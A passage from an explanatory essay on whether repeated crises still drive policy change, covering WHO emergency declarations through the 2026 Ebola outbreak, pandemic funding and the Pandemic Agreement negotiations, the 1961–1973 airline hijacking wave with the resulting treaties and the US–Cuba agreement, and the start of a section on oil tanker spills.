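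WHO's director-general then normally calls a committee of experts on the disease and decides, with their advice, whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The regulations define this as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. A declaration brings no money and compels nobody, but WHO issues temporary recommendations with it, on matters such as screening travellers, and reviews them every three months. A declaration works mainly by alerting governments, so it would lose most of its value if they stopped paying attention.

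The condition "unusual or unexpected" resembles Birkland's requirement that a focusing event be rare. But an event can be reportable without meeting that condition, and WHO has declared emergencies over Ebola three times and mpox twice.

### Nine declarations since 2009

| Emergency | Declared | Ended | Deaths | Main changes that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza ("swine flu") | April 2009 | August 2010 | about 18,500 confirmed | WHO began naming its emergency committees' members; agreement on sharing influenza viruses (2011) |
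| Polio | May 2014 | still in force | few; polio mainly paralyses | Vaccination advice for travellers from affected countries |
| Ebola, West Africa | August 2014 | March 2016 | about 11,300 | WHO emergency fund (2015) and emergencies programme (2016) |
| Zika | February 2016 | November 2016 | few; thousands of babies born with brain damage | No major international reform |
| Ebola, eastern Congo | July 2019 | June 2020 | 2,287 | Global stockpile of Ebola vaccine (2021) |
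| COVID-19 | January 2020 | May 2023 | about 7 million reported | Amended regulations (2024); Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
| Mpox, worldwide | July 2022 | May 2023 | about 140 | No major international reform |
| Mpox, mainly central Africa | August 2024 | September 2025 | over 800 by September 2024, including suspected cases | A system for allocating scarce mpox vaccine |
| Ebola, Congo and Uganda | May 2026 | still in force | 6,209 confirmed by 2 December | None so far |

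Some of the death counts are more complete than others. Later estimates for the 2009 influenza range from about 150,000 to 575,000, and WHO estimates that COVID-19 led to 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone. Even so, the size of a disaster seems to predict reform better than the number of emergencies that came before it. The largest reforms followed the sixth emergency declaration, over COVID-19, while the fourth, over Zika, changed little.

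Health officials confirmed the West African Ebola outbreak in March 2014, and WHO took 138 days to declare an emergency. For the outbreak in eastern Congo, it took 350 days, counting from August 2018. WHO's committee three times advised against declaring an emergency in Congo, the third time because it thought that the risk of wider international spread was low and that a declaration could hurt the country's economy. WHO declared the emergency in July 2019, after a case reached Goma, a city with an international airport.

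WHO declared the 2026 Ebola outbreak an emergency on 17 May, two days after Congo publicly confirmed it (*Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, WHO 2026). Three days later, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the director-general, told reporters that no director-general had ever before declared an emergency without first convening a committee (remarks published by WHO, 2026).

WHO's officials were by far the quickest to act on Ebola the third time, perhaps because critics had attacked both earlier delays. If they had grown used to the disease, we would expect them to have been slowest. But the Congolese outbreak was the country's seventeenth, and the earlier ones did slow its detection. Laboratories first tested for the Zaire species of the virus, which their equipment was designed to find. The samples came back negative because the outbreak was of the rarer Bundibugyo species, for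 which no approved vaccine or treatment existed.

The fast alarm over Ebola did not bring enough help. CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reported the funding shortfall in mid-July. By 16 August there were 5,021 confirmed cases and 2,378 deaths. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) quotes Tedros saying that the epidemic "had a big head start, and we are still playing catch-up". WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) puts the total at 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December, compared with more than 28,600 in West Africa from 2014 to 2016.

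Observers disagree about how well other countries responded. allAfrica's *Delayed International Support Has Hampered Efforts to Contain and Treat Ebola* (2026), by an epidemiologist who worked in Sierra Leone in 2015, argues that help came late. Cullinan's *DRC’s Ebola Outbreak* (2026) says that the world came to Congo's aid quickly, but that after four months nobody could say for sure how many agencies were there or how many people they employed. *Ebola in DRC*, by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), describes the outbreak as still out of control after six months, with persistent gaps between resources and action.

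Both could be right, since money and staff can arrive quickly and still fail to reach patients. The shortage is also not good evidence of habituation, because it has other possible explanations. The United States had left WHO and closed its main aid agency before the outbreak began, although within two weeks of the declaration it promised $112 million in direct help. Armed groups controlled some of the affected areas. WHO also rated the global risk as low, so distant governments had less reason to be afraid.

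### Panic and neglect

Public health specialists call the usual pattern of outbreak funding "panic and neglect". During an outbreak, governments quickly approve large sums. Once it ends, they let laboratories and stockpiles run down and lose trained staff, so they are unprepared for the next outbreak. A World Bank working group used the phrase in the title of its 2017 report on financing preparedness.

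Funding before and after the West African Ebola epidemic followed this pattern closely. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than many people had feared, and parliaments accused governments of overreacting. WHO then cut its budget for outbreaks and crises from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15. Ebola began spreading in Guinea in December 2013, just before the lower budget took effect. A year later the US Congress approved $5.4 billion in emergency money, about $1 billion of it to help other countries detect and contain outbreaks. By early 2018 that money was running out, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention planned to wind down this work in 39 of 49 countries, though later funding made the cut smaller.

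Ordinary budgets changed less than emergency ones, and they mostly fell. After the attacks of 2001, the main American grant for state and local health emergencies began at about $940 million a year. By 2020 it had fallen to $675 million, roughly half its original value after inflation.

After Ebola, the World Bank also tried to arrange outbreak funding in advance. Investors bought bonds that paid interest, but if an outbreak met certain conditions, the bonds would lose value and the Bank would give the money to poor countries. The scheme's insurance did not pay out for the 2018–2020 Ebola epidemic in Congo because the disease did not kill enough people in a second country. It paid about $196 million for COVID-19, but only in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic was well under way. This form of absorption barely worked, unlike cyber insurance, which reaches a company within days of an attack.

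Emergency spending was far larger for COVID-19 than for earlier outbreaks, but it then declined as it had before. In 2022 WHO and the World Bank estimated that the world needed to spend another $10.5 billion a year on preparedness. President Biden asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics, but Congress did not provide it. In 2023 Congress took back about $27 billion of unspent COVID-19 money as part of a deal on the national debt. A new Pandemic Fund at the World Bank sought at least $2 billion in further pledges in 2024 and had about half of that by the end of October.

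The cycle of panic and neglect differs from habituation. Interest fades between outbreaks, as Downs would expect, but the next outbreak can cause as much panic as the last. American homeowners treated flood insurance in much the same way. Habituation in the funding would appear as smaller or slower emergency grants after later outbreaks of similar severity.

Congress took longer to fund the response to Zika than the response to Ebola, but not necessarily because of habituation. Partisan conflict and a less deadly disease would explain the delay even if Ebola had never happened. Congress approved the Ebola money about six weeks after President Obama requested it in November 2014. Obama asked for $1.9 billion for Zika in February 2016 and got $1.1 billion at the end of September, by which time officials had already diverted more than $500 million from the Ebola money. Zika killed few people,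 and the bill stalled partly because the parties disagreed about whether a family planning organisation could receive any of the funds.

### Getting tired of COVID-19

During a single long outbreak, people might tire of the news, the precautions, or both. Officials worried about this "pandemic fatigue" from early 2020, and some feared that imposing restrictions too soon would use up the public's patience.

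*A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Anna Petherick, Rafael Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) tested for habituation using surveys of 238,797 people in 14 countries between March and December 2020, along with data on people's movements and government restrictions in 124 countries. People kept their distance from others less and less but wore masks more and more, whereas a simple loss of interest in the danger should have made them less careful in every way. The fall in distancing also slowed over time, and distancing recovered slightly in the later months.

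Petherick and colleagues explain the difference by how much effort each precaution takes. Wearing a mask is easy and becomes a habit, while staying away from friends and work gets harder the longer it lasts. People can therefore get used to a precaution as well as to a danger, and getting used to a precaution makes them safer. Distancing declined less in countries where people trusted one another more, which suggests that repeated exposure to the same threat was not the only cause.

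Others doubted that fatigue was a useful idea. Stephen Reicher and John Drury, two British psychologists, argued in the *BMJ* in 2021 that most people in Britain had kept to the rules even as the rules grew harder to bear. The main exception was staying at home after a positive test or contact with a case, which they said many people did not do because they could not afford to miss work. A government that mistook this for fatigue might issue sterner warnings when sick pay would have helped more.

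The evidence on news is closer to true habituation. In *Desensitization to Fear-Inducing COVID-19 Health News on Twitter* (2021), Hannah Stevens, Yoo Jung Oh and Laramie Taylor measured anxious language in 1,465 news articles and the Twitter posts that linked to them over eleven months. The odds that a post would be anxious were 2.65 times as high if it linked to an anxious article, but this association was much weaker when the American death toll was high. The articles also became less anxious as deaths rose, so readers were seeing calmer news as well as reacting less to alarming news.

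Some of this was probably learning. In March 2020 readers could learn something new about the virus from an article about a crowded hospital, but by December most of them knew what the virus could do. People who kept posting about COVID-19 after several months may also have differed from those who posted at the start. Mentions of the pandemic at the Hong Kong counselling service similarly declined after a delay. Governments spent heavily on vaccines during the same eleven months, so weaker reactions to news evidently did not prevent a large response.

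### Two declarations for mpox

Mpox, a relative of smallpox that causes fever and painful sores, is the only disease besides Ebola to have prompted more than one declaration, and its two emergencies came only two years apart. By the 2022 declaration, 75 countries had reported 17,186 cases and 77 deaths. Six members of the expert committee favoured a declaration and nine opposed it, but Tedros made one anyway. Three days after the 2024 declaration, the count for that year was over 15,600 cases and 537 deaths. About 96 per cent of the cases were in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

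These figures imply a death rate among reported cases of 0.4 per cent in the first emergency and 3.4 per cent in the second. The 2024 count includes many cases that no laboratory had confirmed, so the rates are only roughly comparable, but the second outbreak was clearly deadlier. WHO still acted promptly the second time, declaring the emergency on the day its committee met. The African Union's health agency had declared its first continental emergency the day before.

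The public in Europe and North America probably paid less attention to mpox in 2024 than in 2022. Habituation could account for that, since the disease was no longer new and the first emergency had ended without the catastrophe that some feared. The harmless near misses that Dillon and Tinsley studied had a similar effect. But distance alone could explain much of the difference, because the 2022 outbreak had spread through European and American cities and the 2024 outbreak hardly reached them. In a 2018 comparison of the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg suggested that international action came faster once Americans were infected.

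Vaccine supply supports this explanation. Rich countries bought and used most of the available doses in 2022, although people had been dying of mpox in central Africa for decades. Congo's first shipment arrived in September 2024, after the second emergency declaration. If repetition had weakened the world's response, Congo should have received more help in the first emergency than in the second.

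The United States had more than 30,000 mpox cases in 2022–23. A second outbreak of that size could help show whether a weaker response comes from habituation or from being far from the outbreak, but the country has not had one.

### "Narrative numbing"

COVID-19 may also have weakened people's reactions to disasters unrelated to disease. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a study in *Review of Policy Research* that builds on Birkland's work, argues that the pandemic's information overload, false claims and political polarisation have weakened both focusing events and the stories that advocates tell about them. Advocates need those stories to persuade the public that, for example, a flooded town shows a failure of planning and that a particular law would prevent the next flood.

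Researchers used Google searches to measure public attention to 18 hurricanes, six from before the pandemic, six during it and six after. They tracked searches for each hurricane for a year. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it.

The later hurricanes are the most important evidence. A pandemic can crowd out other news while it lasts, as Downs thought any new issue would, but that effect should have ended with the emergency. The decline continued, so something else changed, or at least these later storms were different.

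It is much less clear that misinformation and polarisation were the cause, because the study measured only searches and inferred the cause. People may have moved from Google to social media or weather apps for storm news. With only six hurricanes in each period, one that struck a large city could change the average. The Atlantic also had a record 30 named storms in 2020, so ordinary habituation to hurricanes could explain the decline. If the study's explanation is right, attention should have fallen most among people who saw the most false claims, or in the most politically divided places. Comparing regions could test this without waiting for more hurricanes.

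If numbing spreads from one kind of disaster to another, governments could lose a policy window for reasons unrelated to the problem concerned. That would also be the opposite of what habituation predicts after an unfamiliar crisis.

### The rules that SARS and COVID-19 left behind

SARS, a severe respiratory disease, appeared in southern China in November 2002 and killed 774 people in the following months. China did not report it to WHO until February 2003. The delay broke no rules, because the regulations at the time required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever.

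WHO's member states had asked for better regulations in 1995, after an outbreak of plague in India and while Ebola was spreading in Zaire (now Congo). The revision moved slowly for eight years, but after SARS governments finished it in two. The World Health Assembly, in which all WHO members vote, adopted the new International Health Regulations in May 2005. They cover any event that could become an international emergency, whatever its cause, and created the system for declaring one. This is modest evidence that the political effects of crises can accumulate, since the outbreaks of the mid-1990s led officials to start a draft and SARS gave them a reason to complete it.

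WHO's constitution made this easier than it would have been with a treaty. Regulations that the Assembly adopts become binding on every member that does not reject them within a fixed period. No parliament has to ratify them, so a government that has lost interest is bound by default, whereas it would not be bound by a treaty it never got around to ratifying.

The duty to spend money proved weaker than the duty to report. The 2005 regulations gave countries until 2012 to build basic systems for detecting and containing outbreaks. By 2014 only about a third of them said they had done so, though the regulations remained in force.

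After COVID-19, governments pursued two sets of rules at once. They amended the International Health Regulations on 1 June 2024, less than two years after formal talks began. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a contagious disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. They also require each country to name an authority responsible for the regulations. They create a mechanism to help countries find money, but do not set how much anyone must give. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for countries that had not rejected them, as the United States had that July.

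The second set of rules, the Pandemic Agreement, is a new treaty. The Assembly began the process in December 2021 and set a deadline of May 2024, which negotiators missed. The United States left the negotiations in January 2025. On 19 May 2025, a committee approved the text by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, and the Assembly adopted it the next day. WHO describes it as legally binding and as the world's first pandemic agreement.

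The agreement needs 60 ratifications to come into force. As of early December 2026 it had none, because countries cannot sign or ratify it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them.

### Who shares the virus and who gets the vaccine

The annex would set up a system of pathogen access and benefit-sharing. A country that found a dangerous new virus would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, companies that joined the system would give WHO access to some of the vaccines, treatments and tests they made from this material. The agreement sets a target of 20 per cent of their production during a pandemic emergency, with at least half of that donated.

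Negotiators were supposed to finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2026 but did not. In June, an *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026), published by WHO, urged governments to help the world "finish what it started". In July, negotiators agreed that they needed more talks (WHO, 2026). WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026) describes an eighth meeting in September, shortly before the UN General Assembly met on pandemics. After a ninth meeting in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the COVID-19 emergency began.

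Some of those involved fear that interest is fading. In September one of the agreement's architects warned about the effects of delay, according to Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026). Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health and a co-chair of the original negotiations, joined the leadership of the annex talks in November, according to Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026).

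The rival explanation is that governments disagree about who should pay and who should benefit, and would still disagree if they paid more attention to the subject. Many developing countries want firm guarantees of vaccines, and of help to make their own, before they promise to share samples and data. During COVID-19 they watched rich countries buy up the early doses. Countries with large drug companies want quick access to pathogens and worry that heavy obligations would discourage companies from joining or from doing research.

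The September talks support this explanation. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that delegates discussed what a country must do when it detects a pathogen, which laboratories and databases may take part, how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential", and who an advisory group should report to. Each point affects who controls the samples and who owes something for using them. Some delegations said the stakes were too high to rush. Ramakrishnan writes for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries' interests, but the reason these delegations gave suggests that they had not grown bored with the subject.

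Comparing the parts of the new rules is a better test of whether lost attention was the main obstacle. Governments negotiated the amendments and the agreement in the same years, after the same pandemic, while public interest was falling. They agreed on a new level of alarm, on planning and on general principles, but postponed the part that would oblige specific companies to give up specific doses. If lost attention had been the main obstacle, it should have delayed every part.

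The Ebola epidemic of 2026 might have restored any attention that the annex negotiations had lost. WHO declared the emergency in the month the annex was due, and researchers urgently needed samples of the virus and vaccines against it. By the time more than 6,000 people had died, the deadline had been extended by a year. Habituation to Ebola could explain the delay, but so could the low risk to most of the negotiating countries.

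More fear of a pandemic might not help countries reach an agreement. It makes an agreement more valuable, but it also makes every government keener to keep vaccines for its own people. In 2021, when public attention was very high, rich countries began the treaty process and also bought several times as many doses as they needed. Attention probably helped to start the negotiations, but it also gave rich governments a reason to resist the treaty's most important term.

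Governments have settled a smaller version of this dispute before. In late 2006 Indonesia stopped sending WHO samples of a deadly bird flu virus, because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Talks began in 2007 and continued through the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when rich countries again bought most of the vaccine. In 2011 the World Health Assembly adopted a framework under which companies that use WHO's influenza network help pay for it and sign contracts promising vaccines or other benefits in a pandemic. By then the swine flu emergency had been over for nine months, and few people outside the negotiations were still thinking about it.

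## Aircraft hijackings, 1961 to 1973

Public attention mattered much more in ending the airliner hijacking crisis than in reaching the 2011 agreement on influenza viruses. For several years, American officials and airlines treated hijackings as a costly nuisance. Then, within a hundred days of one frightening flight in November 1972, the United States began searching every airline passenger and signed an agreement with Cuba that it had sought since 1968.

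The first hijacker of an American airliner diverted a flight from Miami to Cuba on 1 May 1961. The yearly counts below come from *Hijacking Statistics* (1975) by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American air safety. The FAA called an attempt successful if the hijacker took control and reached a destination or objective.

| Year | Attempts on American airliners | Successful |
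|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 5 | 3 |
| 1962–64 | 0 | – |
| 1965 | 4 | 1 |
| 1966–67 | 0 | – |
| 1968 | 17 | 13 |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 |
| 1970 | 25 | 17 |
| 1971 | 25 | 11 |
| 1972 | 27 | 8 |
| 1973 | 1 | 0 |
| 1974 | 3 | 0 |

William Landes's *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* counts 124 American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, ten fewer than the FAA. It counts 19 in the rest of the world from 1961 to 1967, 174 from 1968 to 1972, and 56 from 1973 to 1976. The annual worldwide total peaked at 85 in 1969, according to Porat's *Plane Hijackings between Cuba and the United States* (2024). Most hijackings killed nobody. Our World in Data's *Airline hijackings were once common but are very rare today* gives 46 deaths in 305 hijackings during the five peak years, with 25 of the deaths in 1972.

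### Hijackings to Cuba become routine

The US government at first treated many hijackers as refugees. From 1947, people fleeing communist rule in Eastern Europe forced pilots to fly west, and Western governments gave them asylum. The United States later did the same for Cubans escaping Fidel Castro's revolution. Porat describes a case in which all nine hijackers received asylum even though they had murdered a guard on board.

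In August 1961, when hijackers were flying in both directions between the United States and Cuba, Cuba proposed that each country return the other's hijackers. The Kennedy administration agreed to return planes and boats but not people. In December 1968 the United States made Cuba much the same proposal, and Cuba refused.

By then both countries had learned to handle the flights smoothly. Pilots carried Spanish phrases to tell hijackers that the plane had mechanical trouble and could not reach Cuba. Air traffic controllers in Miami had a direct telephone line to their Cuban counterparts. The Swiss embassy in Havana, which looked after American interests there, had a form letter that airlines could use to ask for their planes back. Time's *What Can Be Done About Skyjacking* (1969) counted 46 hijackings to Cuba since May 1961, with no deaths or injuries.

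Officials were concerned but not alarmed. *Memorandum from the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (Kissinger, 1969) forwarded to President Nixon a report by Secretary of State William Rogers. Rogers wrote that no hijacking had yet caused "a serious international problem", but that a fatal accident could, or a hijacking to a country, such as North Korea, that might keep the plane or the people on it.

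Rogers had also heard that screening passengers before they boarded was unlikely to stop hijackers. The airlines did not want screening, and Koerner (2013) writes in *The Skies Belong to Us* that they had enough influence in Washington to block any security measure that might inconvenience their customers. An FAA task force that first met in February 1969 therefore looked for a method most travellers would never notice. Its psychologist, John Dailey, studied more than seventy past hijackings to find what the hijackers had in common. From 1970 the major airlines used weapon detectors, but only on passengers who fitted a profile.

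The airlines' resistance made some economic sense. Landes later estimated that screening everyone cost about 26 cents a passenger, not counting time spent in queues. At that price, screening was worthwhile only if being hijacked cost a passenger the equivalent of $77,000 to $219,000, far more than the cost of an unplanned night in Havana. If we value a life, for illustration, at $1 million in the money of the time, hijackings would have had to kill between 8 and 22 per cent of the people on board to justify screening through deaths alone. They killed far fewer.

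The record therefore partly justified the calm of 1969. But an airliner controlled by an armed stranger, perhaps without enough fuel to reach Havana, was in danger even if it returned safely. Such flights were near misses of the kind Dillon and Tinsley studied, and dozens of safe returns could easily have made the danger look smaller than it was.

### Hostages, ransoms and a nuclear site

Most hijackers of flights to Cuba had wanted transport, and released everyone when they got it. In July 1968, the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP) began hijacking aircraft to take hostages. It seized an Israeli airliner flying from Rome, took it to Algiers, and held twelve Israeli men for a month, until Israel agreed to exchange them for Arab prisoners.

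On 6 September 1970 the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine seized three airliners bound for New York. Hijackers took two to Dawson's Field, a desert airstrip in Jordan, and the third, a Pan Am jumbo jet, to Cairo, where they got everyone off and blew it up. Three days later the group brought a British plane to Dawson's Field. The group held hundreds of people hostage, blew up the empty planes in front of international news cameras, and freed the last hostages at the end of the month in exchange for prisoners.

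In the United States the new motive was money. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper parachuted from an airliner with $200,000 and disappeared. Landes counts seventeen imitators, who demanded over $300,000 on average. The authorities captured or killed all of them.

On 29 October 1972, four men killed an airline employee in Houston and hijacked a plane to Cuba. Twelve days later, three fugitives seized Southern Airways Flight 49 after it left Birmingham, Alabama. They demanded $10 million, received about $2 million, and threatened to crash the plane into the nuclear site at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. They shot and wounded the co-pilot before the flight ended in Havana, where Cuban police arrested them.

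### The Tokyo, Hague and Montreal conventions

Governments had signed all three of the main aviation security treaties before the Southern Airways hijacking. The first, adopted in Tokyo in September 1963, predated the hijacking wave of 1968 to 1972. It came out of a study of crimes aboard aircraft that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, had been conducting since 1953, according to ICAO's *Legal Instruments related to Aviation Security*. The convention requires the country where a hijacked plane lands to return the plane and let the passengers and crew continue their journey. An early American draft would also have required countries to extradite and punish hijackers, but the final text did not.

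By February 1969 only eight countries had ratified the Tokyo Convention, which needed twelve to come into force. The United States ratified it that September, and it came into force on 4 December. The hijackings probably sped up ratification, as disasters did for a stalled treaty on oil tankers. But Cuba, where most American hijackers were going, did not join until 2001, according to ICAO's list of the parties, *Convention de Tokyo*.

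The second treaty dealt with punishment. In September 1968 ICAO's member states asked for urgent work on hijacking, and in November American diplomats proposed that nobody who hijacked an airliner should receive asylum. Porat reports that State Department officials had decided that the scale of the crime now outweighed the right of asylum, which their predecessors had defended for twenty years. Denmark, Britain, Algeria and several South American countries resisted. According to the Commonwealth's account of the treaty, an ICAO subcommittee drafted a convention in 1969, the year before Dawson's Field.

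The Dawson's Field hijackings helped to break the deadlock. On 9 September 1970, while the hostages were still in the desert, the UN Security Council called on countries to take all possible legal steps against hijacking. Delegates from 77 countries met in The Hague that December and adopted a compromise. The *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (text published by Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 1976) requires each party to make hijacking punishable by severe penalties. A country that finds a hijacker on its territory must either extradite them or submit the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". The prosecutors decide as they would for any serious crime, so they may still decline to bring charges, a gap also found in the UN Cybercrime Convention.

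The Hague Convention came into force on 14 October 1971, a little over three years after ICAO's members had asked for action. *The Hague Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Seizure of Aircraft* (2009), a law article, says that countries had seldom reacted so quickly to an international wrong. That claim is fair by the standards of treaty-making, but by then hijackers had been forcing planes across borders for 24 years.

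The third treaty deals with sabotage. On 21 February 1970 bombs exploded on two airliners in Europe, and one of them crashed, killing all 47 people on board. An emergency session of ICAO's assembly ordered a draft that June, and governments adopted the convention in Montreal on 23 September 1971. The text in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Suppression of Unlawful Acts* (1974) covers bombing or damaging an aircraft, violence on board that endangers a flight, and attacks on navigation equipment. It repeats the duty to extradite suspects or submit their cases for prosecution. The convention came into force on 26 January 1973.

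### Universal screening and the agreement with Cuba

The Southern Airways hijacking led to two narrower measures. On 5 December 1972 the FAA ordered American airlines to search all passengers and their hand luggage from 5 January 1973. The rule was domestic, so it needed no other country's consent. The airlines had already tested the screening equipment on selected passengers.

The other measure required Cuba's cooperation. Within days of the hijacking, Havana radio announced that Cuba was ready to discuss a broad agreement. Vallimarescu (1973) notes in *Memorandum From Serban Vallimarescu of the National Security Council Staff* that Cuba made this offer after the latest hijackings, by people "of a clearly criminal nature." On 25 November, Swiss diplomats acting for the United States met Cuban officials, who brought a draft. The two governments still had no diplomatic relations, but they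 had used the same Swiss channel in 1965 to arrange flights for refugees (Preece, *United States-Cuba Hijacking Agreement*).

The agreement took effect on 15 February 1973. Under the text in the United Nations' *Exchange of notes constituting an agreement relating to hijacking of aircraft* (1974), each country had to either return hijackers of planes or boats or try them for the offence with the most severe penalty. It also had to send back the passengers, the plane and any ransom. It could show leniency only to people who were wanted for strictly political reasons, faced a real and imminent danger of death, had no other way to escape, and had not extorted money or injured anyone. The agreement had a five-year term, and either side could leave with six months' notice.

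Despite their hostility, both governments had something to gain from an agreement. Cuba was receiving violent criminals who had no interest in its revolution and came because it would not extradite them. According to Porat, Cuba also feared a disaster that would damage its reputation, and wanted better relations with Latin American countries, since hijackers were bringing their planes to Havana too. The United States wanted to deny hijackers a refuge. Neither government had to give up its wider policy. Nixon checked that the agreement did not imply normal relations, and Rogers told reporters that it did not.

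The terms also settled the disputes that had sunk earlier talks. According to Vallimarescu, Cuba had insisted on the return of people who had left illegally, including those already in the United States, and on a ban on raids by Cuban exiles. The final text required each country to punish anyone who organised such attacks from its territory, but it applied only to future acts, so exiles already in the United States were safe. The agreement was also reciprocal, which Cuba had demanded throughout.

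The agreement did not last its full term. Castro denounced it on 15 October 1976, after a bomb destroyed a Cuban airliner and killed all 73 people on board. He blamed the United States. The State Department's *Message From the Department of State to the Swiss Embassy in Havana* called Castro's decision "unjustified and arbitrary".

### How much screening and the agreement achieved

Hijacking attempts on American airliners fell from 27 in 1972 to one in 1973. Landes tested whether a greater risk of capture and punishment explained the decline, or whether hijacking had been a fad that was ending anyway. In 1968 the authorities caught 15 per cent of hijackers within a year. The share rose to 60 per cent in 1972 and 100 per cent from 1973 to 1976.

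Landes used the number of hijackings abroad to measure the strength of the fad. The chance of capture averaged 45 per cent in 1968–72. If it had been 80 per cent throughout, and the fad just as strong, an estimated 68 to 78 of the 124 American hijackings would not have happened. Halving the strength of the fad would have prevented only an estimated 19 to 23.

Landes then used the pattern up to 1972 to predict how many hijackings would have occurred from 1973 to 1976 without screening or any further rise in the risk of capture. The main estimates are 41 to 60 more than the 11 that took place, though the paper's summary gives the upper figure as 67. Landes attributes about 55 per cent of the reduction to airport screening and the rest to the greater risk of capture once a hijacking had begun.

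The agreement with Cuba could account for only part of that second effect, because the share of hijackers trying to reach Cuba fell from about 96 per cent in 1969 to 25 per cent in 1972. If we credit the agreement with a quarter of the remaining 45 per cent, it prevented about five to seven hijackings in nearly four years.

Hijackings also fell abroad, which is a reason for some caution about these estimates. By Landes's counts, foreign hijackings per year were on average about 57 per cent lower from 1973 to 1976 than from 1968 to 1972, and American hijackings were 88 per cent lower. Some of the American decline might have happened without universal screening, although other countries were tightening their security too. The American success rate had also been falling since 1969, as the table shows.

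Hijacking continued into the 1980s. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Aircraft Hijackings and Other Criminal Acts Against Civil Aviation* (1983) records nine attempts on scheduled American airliners in 1982. Three succeeded, including two in which hijackers threatened to start a fire with petrol, or something that smelled like it, unless the crew flew them to Cuba.

### More hijackings or a different kind?

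Universal screening followed 1972, a year with a third fewer hijacking attempts than the record year of 1969 and a quarter as many successes. This timing suggests that the government didn't act simply because incidents had built up pressure. The hijackers of 1972 were more frightening, however, and the threat to Oak Ridge put people on the ground at risk. Rogers had told Nixon in 1969 that hijacking could become a serious problem if there was a fatal accident, and the Southern Airways flight nearly had one.

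Cuba's behaviour is stronger evidence that the change in kind mattered. It left an American draft agreement unanswered in 1970, when hijacked planes were arriving regularly, but offered talks within days of the Southern Airways hijacking. By then, Cuba had stopped promoting armed revolution in Latin America, and Nixon was seeking better relations with the Soviet Union and had won re-election three days before the hijacking. These changes made an agreement easier but do not explain why Cuba made its offer that week.

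The earlier hijackings still mattered. Before hijackers had hurt anyone on a flight to Cuba, the number of hijackings alone led American diplomats to abandon their position on asylum and ICAO to begin drafting a convention. When a new kind of hijacking appeared, governments already had that draft, a working channel through the Swiss and tested detectors. The new kind also had to recur before it had its full effect. Dawson's Field led to armed guards on some American flights but not to universal searches, and the FAA issued its order only after a year of ransom demands had followed D. B. Cooper's jump.

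In the laboratory, a strong new stimulus can restore an animal's response to a familiar one. Something similar may have happened with hijackings, since the new measures applied to every hijacker, including the peaceful ones whom both governments had tolerated for years. But an observer who had never grown used to hijackings would also have reacted strongly in 1972, because the long record of safe returns was reassuring only as long as hijackers kept wanting the same thing.

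Governments did not agree on every measure against hijacking, even after a more frightening kind of attack emerged. On 19 June 1972 the international pilots' federation called a 24-hour worldwide strike to demand action against countries that sheltered hijackers. The United States pressed for a convention that would impose sanctions on those countries. Negotiators met in Washington that September and failed to agree. A full conference in Rome also failed a year later, when attempts to hijack American airliners had almost stopped. Fading urgency may have contributed to the failure in Rome, but it cannot explain the earlier one in Washington.

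## Oil tanker spills, 1967 to 1978

Governments that wanted stricter rules for oil tankers got their treaty, helped by a run of accidents, while those that wanted sanctions on countries sheltering hijackers never did. By the end of 1976, only three countries had ratified a 1973 treaty on pollution from ships. That winter, a series of tankers exploded, sank or ran aground in and near American waters. By February 1978, a conference in London had rewritten the treaty into one that governments were willing to ratify.

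### The *Torrey Canyon* and the conventions of 1969

On 18 March 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground between Land's End and the Isles of Scilly with 119,328 tons of crude oil, according to i-law's *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*. Oil fouled beaches in Cornwall and Brittany, and British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. The ship was Liberian and lay in international waters, so Britain's right to bomb it was doubtful.

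The Inter-Governmental Maritime Consultative Organization (IMCO), the United Nations agency renamed the International Maritime Organization (IMO) in 1982, called an extraordinary meeting within two months, according to MarineLink. In 1969 governments adopted two conventions. One allows a country to act on the high seas against a ship that threatens its coast with oil, and the other makes shipowners liable for the damage from oil spills. The IAEA's *IMCO*, a 1979 article on the agency's first twenty years, says some delegates thought the liability limits were too low. A 1971 convention therefore set up an international compensation fund.

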